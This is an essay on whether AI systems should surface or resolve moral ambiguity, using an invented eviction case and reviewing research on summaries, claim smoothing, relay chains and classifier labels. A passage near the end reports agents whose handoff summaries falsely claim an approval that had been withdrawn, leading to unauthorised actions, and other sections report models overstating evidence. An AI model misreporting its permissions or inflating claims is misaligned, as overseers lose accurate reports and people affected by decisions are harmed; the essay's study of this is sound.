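# Should AI systems show decision makers moral ambiguity or resolve it for them?

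## Moral ambiguity and the ways an AI system can pass it on

AI systems do more and more of the reading that comes before a decision. They summarise case files, label cases and recommend actions, and a downstream decision maker, which may be a person, an institution or another AI system, then acts on the output. Many of these cases are morally ambiguous, meaning that informed, reasonable people could defend different choices because values conflict, a rule is unclear or morally relevant facts are missing. An AI system can surface the ambiguity by passing on the conflict, the gaps or the range of defensible answers, or it can resolve the ambiguity by settling the matter internally and passing on only the result.

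In an invented case, a housing officer at a public landlord must decide whether to end a tenancy. The file is 30 pages long. The tenant owes five months' rent and cares for a disabled brother, who lives in the same flat. A neighbour has complained of shouting at night, and the tenant disputes the complaint. The landlord's policy allows an officer to end a tenancy after three months of arrears, except in cases of "exceptional hardship", which it does not define.

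The officer has many such files and gives this one to an AI system. It might return a summary of five lines:

> Tenant is five months in arrears.
> No repayment plan is in place.
> A neighbour has complained about noise at night.
> Tenant has caring responsibilities.
> Policy permits ending a tenancy after three months of arrears.

Or the system might return a label, "high risk, 0.72", or a recommendation, "proceed". Every line of the summary is accurate, but an officer who read only the summary would not learn that the tenant disputes the complaint, that the person being cared for is a disabled brother, or that the policy has an exception. The officer would learn even less from the label or the recommendation.

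Only the officer can end the tenancy, whichever of these outputs the system gives. But Robinson (2023) points out in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* that advice also has moral effects, and that an advisory AI without them would be useless. And people often accept automated outputs without checking them enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

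Some of the difficulty in the housing file comes from missing facts. Nothing in the 30 pages explains why the rent stopped, or where the brother would live if the tenancy ended. If the benefits office cut off a payment by mistake, eviction is very hard to defend. If the tenant had the money and spent it on something else, eviction is easier to defend. The officer must either act without knowing or hold the case open while the debt grows. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a paper on how to assess moral competence in language models, treats the search for such gaps as part of that competence. On its account, a model should pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, work out what reasons they give, combine the reasons into a judgement, and ask whether it needs more information first. The ability to pick out the relevant features is called moral sensitivity, and finding gaps takes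 a good deal of it, because nothing in a file about rent prompts the reader to ask where the brother would live.

The hardship clause is different, because even knowing everything about the brother would not tell the officer whether "exceptional hardship" includes hardship to someone other than the tenant. *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) draws a related distinction between uncertainty and equivocality, two separate forces in how organizations handle information. Uncertainty is roughly a lack of information. Equivocality is a lack of agreed meaning, where people are unclear what an event amounts to or what to do about it, and they resolve it mostly by talking. Someone has to decide what an unclear rule means, perhaps the head of housing through guidance or a court through a ruling. Until then, two officers can competently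 read the clause in opposite ways.

Even with all the facts and a clear rule that leaves the choice open, the officer may still be torn. Unpaid rent means fewer repairs for the neighbours, and other tenants have lost their homes over smaller debts. The officer must weigh this against the needs of a man who depends on his sibling and did nothing to cause the arrears. This kind of conflict of values within one person shows up in experiments as hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on hypothetical choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Two patients need the same kidney, and they differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose it significantly more often than the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025. The study then reworded the option for the models as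 "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", but they still seldom picked it.

A coin flip is an imperfect sign of moral conflict. Some people may choose it to avoid being the one who decides, a motive that Dickerson and colleagues list. But the rewordings are useful because they separate reasons for indecision that a bare "undecided" would combine. "I need more information" fits an officer who wonders why the rent stopped, while "Both deserve it" fits one who knows why and still can't decide.

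People can disagree even when none of them hesitates. One officer may be certain that the tenancy should end while a colleague is certain that it should not. In the kidney study, answers other than the most common one made up about 17% of human responses across 14 scenarios, even though the patients differed in only one respect in nine of the scenarios. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% to 6.2%.

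Robinson distinguishes moral disagreement from factual disagreement and from clashing preferences. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, they disagree about a fact. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, they agree on the facts but have different preferences. Emma and Fred disagree morally, because Emma believes they have a duty to give their holiday money to charity and Fred believes they have no such duty. Their preferences don't explain the disagreement, since they might want the holiday equally, and both want it only if it is morally permissible. Robinson assumes that one of them is right, but the housing case requires only that reasonable colleagues would defend different choices.

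All four sources differ from factual uncertainty, as the label shows. Suppose that 0.72 is the probability that the tenant will miss another payment within six months. Better data would sharpen that estimate, though not always immediately. Huber (1986) notes in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* that new information can raise uncertainty by casting doubt on what an organization believed. But even if the score is perfectly calibrated, so that 72 of every hundred tenants who receive it miss a payment, the officer still does not know whether a 72% chance of more arrears justifies putting a disabled man out of his home, and a score of 1.00 would not settle that question either.

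Missing facts are a borderline source of moral ambiguity, because someone could in principle find them. They count because the choice between defensible actions depends on them while they are missing. A better forecast of rent payments would not settle how much inquiry a landlord owes a tenant before an eviction, or who should bear the consequences of a wrong guess. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) takes a similar view of choices whose worth becomes clear only as people live with them. It accepts that prediction can estimate some of the outcomes, but argues that an honest system must acknowledge the limits of whatever values it applies, in addition to being transparent and calibrated.

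### Uncertainty absorption

Organizations had this problem long before they had AI. James March and Herbert Simon called it "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958, second edition 1993), a founding text of organization theory. The book had more than 29,000 citations by August 2019, according to *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019). Uncertainty absorption happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence, so the recipients don't learn about that person's doubts. For example, an inspector may see hairline cracks, read an old survey and talk to a worried caretaker, but report only that the building is sound. Everyone who relies on the report then starts from that conclusion.

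March and Simon saw that this gives influence to whoever draws the conclusion. The people who receive it can decide whether to trust the source, but they seldom have the evidence they would need to check the inference. The person who writes the summary therefore supplies the premises of a decision that someone else has the formal authority to make. In the housing case, the officer signs the notice, but the person or system that reduced 30 pages to five lines has already determined most of what the officer will consider when signing it.

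March and Simon were writing mainly about facts. Values make the problem worse in one respect, because a reader who doubts the arrears figure knows what to look up, but one who does not know that anybody made a value judgement has no reason to look for it. A landlord may also now use one AI system to write the summaries for every officer, where it once had several clerks who each had a different sense of what mattered in a file. The same omission would then turn up in every similar case.

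Absorption is not a fault in itself, since an office in which everyone read everything would decide very little. In a chapter with Richard Daft, Huber describes summarising as a sensible response to overload, in which an average replaces a long column of numbers or a conclusion replaces a long report. Done properly, it shortens a message and keeps its meaning. But people who summarise under pressure have to use discretion, which leaves room for distortion, a process Huber and Daft treat separately. They cite findings that people distort messages to fit what they already believe and what they think the recipient needs. They also cite evidence that superiors and subordinates feel surer of communicating accurately when the subject is tangible. If that carries over to the housing office, staff will convey the arrears figure more accurately than the hardship.

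Huber and Daft's most striking example is a chain of military orders from the Vietnam War. In 1967, American troops burned down a hamlet while a reporter was present, and an investigation showed how the order had changed on its way down. The division's order was "On no occasion must hamlets be burned down." The brigade told the battalion not to burn any hamlet unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought that any were there. The company commander told the troops to burn it down. This is one anecdote, which Huber and Daft took from an earlier author. Still, it shows a change in moral content that people tend to miss when they talk about "compression". The brigade's version was longer than the original, but it added an exception to the prohibition. The battalion then turned the exception into a permission,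 and the company commander removed the last condition.

The officer would not necessarily do better alone with the file. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes the loss of fine-grained moral attention under the pressures of scale and administration as a moral loss in its own right, one that AI could help make up for. A tired officer with 40 files may never reach the page about the brother, but an AI system will process it and could put it at the top of the summary.

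### Six ways to respond

Surfacing and resolving are the two ends of a range. Here are six things that an AI system could return for the housing file.

| Behaviour | What the officer would read |
|---|---|
| Resolve silently | "Proceed." |
| Resolve with reasons | "Proceed. Arrears are two months past the policy's limit and there is no repayment plan." |
| Resolve and flag the conflict | "Proceed, on balance. But the hardship clause may cover the brother, and a colleague could reasonably choose to wait." |
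| Lay out the options without choosing | "Ending the tenancy treats this tenant like others in arrears. A repayment plan would protect the brother's care, at the risk of more debt. The policy can support either." |
| Ask a question | "Does the hardship clause apply to people who live with the tenant?" |
| Abstain | "No recommendation. An officer should read the full file." |

A system that resolves the case must use some method to reach its answer, even if nobody chose that method deliberately. Robinson sorts the possible methods into three. A moral solution applies a principle, such as equal treatment of everyone in arrears, and largely ignores who disagrees with it. A compromise solution looks for an outcome that is fair or acceptable given the conflicting views, as one would for Carla and Dan's holiday. An epistemic solution treats the views as evidence about which answer is correct, as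 one would with Alice, Bob and the cinema. Each has supporters in the literature on AI ethics, and Robinson argues that moral disagreement, unlike the other kinds of disagreement, does not make it obvious which to use. If the system answers "proceed", the officer cannot tell which of the three methods produced that answer.

Giving reasons helps with that, up to a point. The officer can check whether the arrears are past the limit. But the reasons in the second row all favour one side, and an officer who reads them may become more confident without learning that there was another side. Giving reasons and flagging a conflict are therefore separate behaviours. Laying out the options goes further, but somebody or something still decides which options to list and how to word each one, so the discretion that Huber and Daft found in summarising remains.

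Asking a question works best for missing facts and unclear rules, because those may have an answer. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) uses a procedure in which a person clarifies an ambiguous task and the model then produces a decision for the original, partly clarified and fully clarified versions. It also tests bad human input by planting flawed premises in the clarified tasks. According to the paper, having a human in the loop protects nobody if the model simply accepts those premises. An officer who replies "the clause covers tenants only" from a hazy memory of a training day makes the exchange look unambiguous, even though the case is still ambiguous.

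A system that abstains avoids imposing an answer, but it also withholds whatever it found in the file. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts should be candid with decision makers about what they do and do not know. It also warns that expert advice can do harm if it is so hesitant that other people's overstated claims displace it. In the housing office, the overstated claim might come from the neighbour.

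Sometimes most ways of passing on ambiguity are unavailable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests language models on time-pressured choices with exactly two answers, which a model cannot escape by "hedging, qualifying, or presenting both sides". In one scenario, a customer clearly wants a direct answer about privacy, but the model is instructed to send a link to the policy. The housing system would be similarly limited if its output went to a program that posts eviction notices and accepts only "yes" or "no". It could not show any ambiguity unless the people who built the program had added a third value and assigned a person to receive it.

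## What summaries leave out

The officer's five-line summary lost the moral conflict, although a summary has far more room to show one than a yes or a no does. The summary was accurate, so checking it against the file for factual errors would have found nothing. A summary can lose a conflict through selecting, merging, rephrasing or ordering the material. A language model does not perform these operations one after another, but each leaves a different kind of gap.

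### How true sentences lose things

The most obvious way a summary leaves things out is by selecting what to keep. The landlord's policy contains a permission and an exception, and the summary kept only the permission. It also kept the neighbour's complaint but dropped the tenant's denial. The exception and the denial matter a good deal in deciding whether to evict, but cutting them is not strange in a file about arrears, since they don't affect how much rent the tenant owes.

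Merging replaces several details with a phrase that covers them all. "Tenant has caring responsibilities" could stand for a disabled brother who would also lose his home, but it would equally fit a tenant who gives an aunt a weekly lift to the shops. Merging can also hide differences in how well claims are established. "The tenancy has led to arrears and a noise complaint" is true, but it puts a documented debt beside an accusation that the tenant rejects. AI research reports can go further and combine separate findings into a new claim that the sources don't support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report which claimed that three techniques, used together, would keep very large models fast. The sources described savings from each technique in particular settings, but none included a test of the combination.

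Rephrasing can remove a doubt but keep the claim. Suppose the neighbour wrote, "I think it's coming from theirs, it sort of sounds like it." The summary "A neighbour has complained about noise at night" is true but omits the neighbour's uncertainty about the source. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges (expressions that weaken a claim) in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after compression. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, and the increase in formal ones was too small to make up for the loss. If summaries of case files follow the same pattern, they will remove the doubts of tenants and neighbours, who write as they talk, more often than those of a surveyor who writes "it is possible that".

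The order of a summary can favour one decision even when no facts are removed. The officer's summary ends with "Policy permits ending a tenancy after three months of arrears", which reads like the conclusion of the four lines above it. Swapping the last two lines would end the summary with the caring responsibilities, and the same five true sentences would then favour waiting. Order also affects which facts remain if the summary is shortened again. A case list that displays the first three lines of each summary would show only the debt, the missing repayment plan and the noise.

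### Overgeneralisation in AI summaries

Scientific writing is a good place to measure such losses because authors usually state the scope of a result with some care. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

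Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained any of three kinds of conclusion and the original did not. A generic conclusion applies a result to a whole category, such as "youths with type 2 diabetes", instead of the people in the trial. A present-tense conclusion extends a past result to the present. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated". An action-guiding conclusion turns a finding into advice, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised results that supported a Mediterranean diet by suggesting that doctors should consider it.

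Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Experts had already summarised the full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians, so the models' summaries of those articles could be compared with human ones. The odds were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles. The experts were writing for other specialists, though, and a university press office might have set a lower standard.

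Asking models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that their summaries would contain a generalised conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained such a conclusion, but DeepSeek included one in 46 summaries after the plain request and in 87 after the request for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired, as it does when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation.

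Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the exceptions, with summaries that did not differ significantly from the originals. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy reduced its generalised summaries from 31 to 24. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries from the same 100 abstracts, twice as many generalisations as in the abstracts themselves, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the summaries were faithful.

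Changing the tense is a minor error, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified. The change closest to a moral judgement, from description to recommendation, was rare, appearing in at most 5% of any older model's summaries under any prompt. The study therefore gives little reason to think that models often slip advice into a summary. It does support the worry that they drop words that limit when a statement applies, such as "except in cases of exceptional hardship".

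There appears to be no direct repeat of this study on 2026 models. The closest work is by Singha Roy and colleagues, who tested seven systems that read many sources and write a report. They call a claim "smoothed" if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. One AI agent searched those documents for evidence supporting each main claim, another for evidence that limited or contradicted it, and a model then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across four sets of questions, GPT 5.6 Luna and Sol scored 3 or more on 23% to 32% of their claims, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45% to 60%, and Gemini Deep Research on 85% to 93%. The scoring was probably harsh, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the flags. But the ranking is no evidence that Claude's earlier advantage carries over to long reports.

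Smoothing was stronger when a question presupposed a choice, such as which of two approaches looks more promising. "Should this tenancy end?" also presupposes a choice.

Instructions worked better here than in the earlier study. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to calibrate its claims and also gave it the full text of its sources, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25%. For Luna it fell from 29% to 12%. Either measure alone had a much smaller effect. In the original setting, Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited, so it had little chance to report the qualifications in them. The instruction to "match the strength of each claim to the evidence" may also have helped because it is more specific than "avoid inaccuracies". A housing system given the whole file would already have the full text, which is an advantage over the original setting.

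Asking for another summary may not help an officer who distrusts the first. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, had models summarise financial texts full of similar names and figures, and sampled ten summaries per text. In 99% of the cases with an error, all ten were grouped as having the same meaning. The grouping is coarse enough that it could put summaries with different figures together, and the errors were wrong facts, not omissions. Even so, agreement among ten summaries is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

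### Whether models notice what matters

Moral sensitivity, the ability to recognise that a fact matters morally, is a separate skill from keeping qualifiers. An AI system could reproduce every qualifier about rent and still treat the brother as background. In two studies, overlapping teams at the Australian National University reached rather different views of moral sensitivity in AI systems.

*Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments with six models. In the first, models and lay people answered questions about 12 moral vignettes from published datasets, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs without scoring them against a key. One question was which answer better identified the morally salient features. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and estimates the chance that system *i* beats system *j* as

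P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Lay people have a β of zero. GPT-4o reached 0.33, which means assessors would prefer its list of features to a lay person's about 58% of the time. GPT-o1, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat lay people on this question, and no model did significantly worse than lay people on any question.

The researchers suspected that the vignettes had made the morally relevant features easy to find. Vignettes leave out details like the weather and the furniture, use verbs such as "steal" and "save", and end with a dilemma, so readers can assume that whatever remains is important. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore prepared 12 new scenarios from everyday narratives, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at finding the features.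 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, with a β of −0.35, or about a 41% chance of being preferred. The same model stayed fairly close to its originals in the summarising study, which suggests that skill at summarising is little guarantee of skill at finding relevant features.

The researchers gave the human answers an advantage by picking the best of several for each vignette, but they did this in both experiments, so it alone does not explain why the models fell behind in the second. Assessors may also have reacted to style. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than lay people on any question, which could mean that lay people are good at this or that the assessors could not recognise expertise. A more serious problem is that the published vignettes may have been in the models' training data and the new scenarios were not, so unfamiliarity might account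 for some of the drop.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by comparing each case with a noisier version. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 vignettes generated by GPT-5.4, which cover different moral concerns in settings from personal relationships to institutions. The noise was irrelevant details within the case, an unrelated chat history, or an unrelated short story with a positive, neutral or negative tone. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list every morally relevant feature of the clean and noisy versions. To compare the lists without anyone judging their quality, a program turned the features into vectors that represent their meaning, matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other list, and averaged the similarities.

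Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A very small model, included to check that the measure could detect failure, scored near or below the level for unrelated cases in several conditions.

Both results could be right. The eight models are newer, and MORPH-1K measures whether a model answers consistently, whereas the earlier experiments measured whether people thought its answer was better than a person's. A model that consistently produces a mediocre list would do well on MORPH-1K and badly in the earlier experiments. The cases also differ in how explicit their moral content is. Kilov and colleagues used a dictionary of moral words to select the clearest examples of each concern, whereas the second experiment in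 *Discerning What Matters* removed such words. Housing files are closer to the cases in that second experiment, since an entry like "household: 2, one in receipt of disability benefit" contains no moral vocabulary.

Stability is also weak evidence that the original list contained the right features. Kilov and colleagues concede that a model could pass with generic answers. "The tenant's welfare is at stake" and "fairness to others matters" would fit the housing file with or without noise, and neither mentions the brother. Averaging can also hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean file. Under noise, nine return with a similarity of 0.86, but the brother disappears, and his closest match scores only 0.61. The average falls to 0.835, still comfortably above the floor. The researchers also pooled three answers for each version of a case before comparing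 the versions. A feature that appeared in only one of the three answers therefore counted as present, but an officer normally gets one summary.

Neither study asked a model to summarise anything. A request to list morally relevant features tells the model what to look for and sets no limit on length. A request for "a five-line summary for the arrears panel" doesn't mention moral features, and the brother and the payment history have to share the five lines. A model might put him first on its list and still write only "caring responsibilities" in the summary. The MORPH-1K result makes it less likely that current models miss him among the other details, but it doesn't show whether they would give him a line in a summary without being asked.

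### Summaries of summaries

Human institutions have lost caveats in the same way, with larger consequences. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public white paper based on it, which a Senate committee compared in its 2004 report. The estimate read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents, according to *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times. The white paper dropped "We assess that". It also omitted an admission that the agencies had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile, according to an account on Global Policy Forum's site. The committee concluded that such cuts had turned assessments into statements of fact. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the public version also left out dissents by the Energy Department and the Air Force,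 and the State Department intelligence bureau's extensive objections on the nuclear programme. The white paper did keep a "probably" before its list of agents, though Carnegie's quotation of the sentence omits it. The classified estimate had many caveats, but it had problems too. The committee's conclusions, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, describe a "layering effect", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying the uncertainties forward.

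Repeated summarising is worse than one bad summary because each summary builds on the last. One AI system might summarise the tenant's file, a second condense that summary for a panel, and a third prepare the agenda. The second system receives "Tenant has caring responsibilities" and nothing about an exception. It writes "No hardship claim noted", which is true of the text it received. The third writes "No hardship", so the agenda now denies the reason to hesitate that the brother's situation provided. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption happens at every step, and a person who checked the panel's version only against the first summary would see nothing wrong.

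Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured this kind of loss over long chains. They asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 100 times. They ran 100 such chains for each text. In a 195-word news story about library renovations, an average of 8.8 of the 26 pieces of information they tracked survived. The town's name always survived and the sum of money usually did, while hedges had a half-life of one relay. Most of the loss occurred within the first 20 relays, and asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost nothing.

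Another of their texts, which is closer to a moral conflict, set out three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data and said that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100% to 59%. The final texts seldom argued for one side, but they tended to omit the fact that people disagreed. Phrases such as "one perspective emphasises" gave way to frameworks and key principles. The count of perspectives relied on keywords, so some of the apparent loss may be rewording. The prompt also invited cuts, and few offices would relay a document 100 times. But hedges had a half-life of one relay, so a hedge could be lost even in a chain of two.

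Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very hesitant to absurdly certain. All of them drifted towards the same moderate tone, and the most assertive texts changed most. As a result, a reader at the end of the chain could no longer tell a shaky claim from a solid one. In a housing office, a rumour about the tenant would sound as certain as an entry in the rent ledger.

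Some chains add hedges. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared reports by AI teams with and without a reviewer who could send a draft back. The reviewed teams' final reports contained more hedges. These came from the revisions, since the first drafts from both kinds of team had about as many hedges as each other. The paper cautions that counting hedges cannot separate well-judged uncertainty from evasion. A reviewer can add "may" to ten sentences without restoring the one doubt that mattered, and the added hedges may make it harder to notice that the doubt is missing.

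When an AI agent acts on a summary, a missing qualifier can change what it does. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents working from model-written summaries answered more readily and less accurately, and traced some failures to summaries that used definite language about ambiguous points. The effect is clearer with permissions. Agents on long tasks often summarise their work, discard the history and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked these handoff summaries against a record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one, the agent wrote that a colleague had approved a change, although the colleague had withdrawn the approval two steps later. False approvals were rare, appearing in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries from two small open models in fresh tests. But when Chu replaced the false sentences with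 neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. In the housing case, a manager might approve an eviction notice and then withdraw the approval until someone has asked about the brother's care, but the handoff would still read "notice approved".

Some of the loss is avoidable. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly tested chains of translation, found that tighter prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. Peters and Chin-Yee also found far fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of zero. But neither remedy can restore what an earlier summary left out. If the first system left out the brother, the third can't mention him, however careful its summary is. The officer, or the next system, needs access to the file.

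## How labels and scores turn disagreement into one answer

Labels such as "high risk, 0.72" leave out even more than summaries do. They usually come from a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories, and moral ambiguity can be lost at each step of building and using one. The landlord might ask ten officers to mark the same old tenancy files as "high risk", meaning that the landlord should move to end the tenancy, or "low risk". The majority's choice becomes each file's training label, and the classifier learns to predict these labels. It then gives each new file a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off determines which action follows.

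### From ten opinions to one label

Labelling removes some of the ambiguity before anyone counts the votes. An officer who is torn still has to choose a label, and one who wants to know why the rent stopped has nowhere to write the question. Counting then removes the disagreement between officers. In the table below, file A resembles the present case, and four of the ten officers think that the hardship clause protects the tenant's brother. In file B, the tenant has moved out and sublets the flat at a profit.

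| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who chose "high risk" | 6 | 10 |
| Officers who chose "low risk" | 4 | 0 |
| Majority label used in training | high risk | high risk |

The classifier receives only the last row, so a disputed eviction and an undisputed one are equally good examples of "high risk".

A classifier trained on majority labels estimates the chance that most of a panel of officers would call a file high risk, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of officers would. Suppose 60% of all officers would mark a certain kind of file high risk. If the landlord picks 11 officers at random, most of them will choose "high risk" about 75% of the time. With 101 officers, that rises to about 98%. A perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore give these files a much higher score if it were trained on the larger panel's labels, even though officers agree no more than before.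 Applying a cut-off then discards most of the information in the score. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same letter.

Hate speech research shows how common such splits can be. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a dataset in which three people had labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on test posts where the three had agreed and 58% of the time where they had not. Its overall accuracy of 69% hid this gap. Part of the gap arises because answers were scored against the majority label, so siding with the one dissenter counted as wrong. The classifier's confidence is harder to excuse, as it averaged 0.71 for wrong answers on posts that people had split between "hate speech"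 and "offensive".

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar gap for classifiers that detect toxic comments. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. AUC falls from 0.95, which makes the problem look solved, to 0.73 when the labels of people outside the majority also count.

Forcing people to choose one answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether chatbot answers were acceptable. Each question had three answers, and three people judged each set. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers each had majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most judges accepted. *Hidden Consensus* attributes this to different cultural and practical outlooks. But participants accepted 65% of all the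 answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of the questions. The count therefore shows only that people often accept more than one answer. That still matters for file A, where all ten officers might have accepted a repayment plan if asked.

### When disagreement is only error

A good reason to use majority voting is that people make mistakes. If three officers each misread one file in ten, independently, the majority will be wrong on fewer than three in a hundred. If all disagreement came from such mistakes, voting would remove nothing worth keeping.

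*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Errors in the answers, which some people may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in another. Differences over how long an answer should be contributed to 38% and 44%, and unclear requests to 20% and 22%. Carelessness therefore explains at most a minority of these disagreements. But many of the rest have nothing to do with morality, since preferring a shorter answer isn't a moral position. Disagreements about refusing unsafe requests were fairly common in one dataset and absent from the other.

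Muhumuza and colleagues tested more directly whether the disagreements came from misreading, using the words that labellers had highlighted to justify their choices. If misreading were the cause, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. For pairs of people who had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had. The result was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the highlights of people who disagreed overlapped about as much as those of people who agreed. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the splits, but some people may still have been careless in choosing a label after reading the post carefully. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three people per post, a single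 two-to-one split could be one person's mistake.

A landlord could learn more by giving officers some of the same files again a month later. Officers whose answers change at random are probably careless or torn, and talking to them would show which. But if the same four officers choose "low risk" both times and cite the hardship clause, a majority vote decides what the clause means rather than correcting a mistake by those officers.

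### Where to put the cut-off

The landlord could train the classifier on whether past tenants repaid their arrears instead of on officers' opinions. Suppose 0.72 is a good estimate of p, the probability that the tenant will not repay. No officers' votes are lost in producing this estimate, but someone must still decide how high p has to be before the tenancy ends.

There are two possible mistakes. A wrong eviction removes a tenant who would have repaid, and a missed eviction keeps one who does not repay. Let C be the cost of each mistake, and suppose for now that the other two outcomes cost nothing. Then

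expected loss from ending the tenancy = (1 − p) × C(wrong eviction)

expected loss from keeping it = p × C(missed eviction)

Ending the tenancy minimises the expected loss when the first quantity is smaller than the second. Adding p × C(wrong eviction) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the cut-off:

p > C(wrong eviction) / (C(wrong eviction) + C(missed eviction))

An officer who thinks a wrong eviction is four times as bad as a missed one needs p to exceed 0.8, so will keep the tenancy when p is 0.72. An officer who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs p to exceed only 0.5, so will end it. They can agree on every fact in the file and trust the same score, but still make opposite decisions.

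We can also use the formula to work out what a label assumes about the two mistakes. At a score of 0.72, the two options have equal expected losses if a wrong eviction is 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a missed one. Whoever set the system to print "high risk" at this score therefore assumed that a wrong eviction is less than about 2.6 times as bad. They may not have noticed, because 0.5 is a common default threshold and looks neutral, although it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

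The assumption that the other two outcomes involve no loss is doubtful here. It implies that evicting a tenant who would not have repaid does no harm, but the brother loses his home whether or not the tenant would have repaid. If an officer thinks this harm alone is as bad as a missed eviction, ending the tenancy never has the lower expected loss, even when p is 1, so the officer has no use for a cut-off.

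### Whether an adviser can leave the values to others

A system that reports only "high risk" has a cut-off built in, while one that reports only a score, such as 0.72, seems to leave the choice of cut-off to the officer. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether advisers can avoid value judgements in this way.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot do their job without making value judgements. Part of that job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought this argument was stronger than the familiar ones that scientists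 choose their topics or have human biases, because it makes value judgements part of the scientific method.

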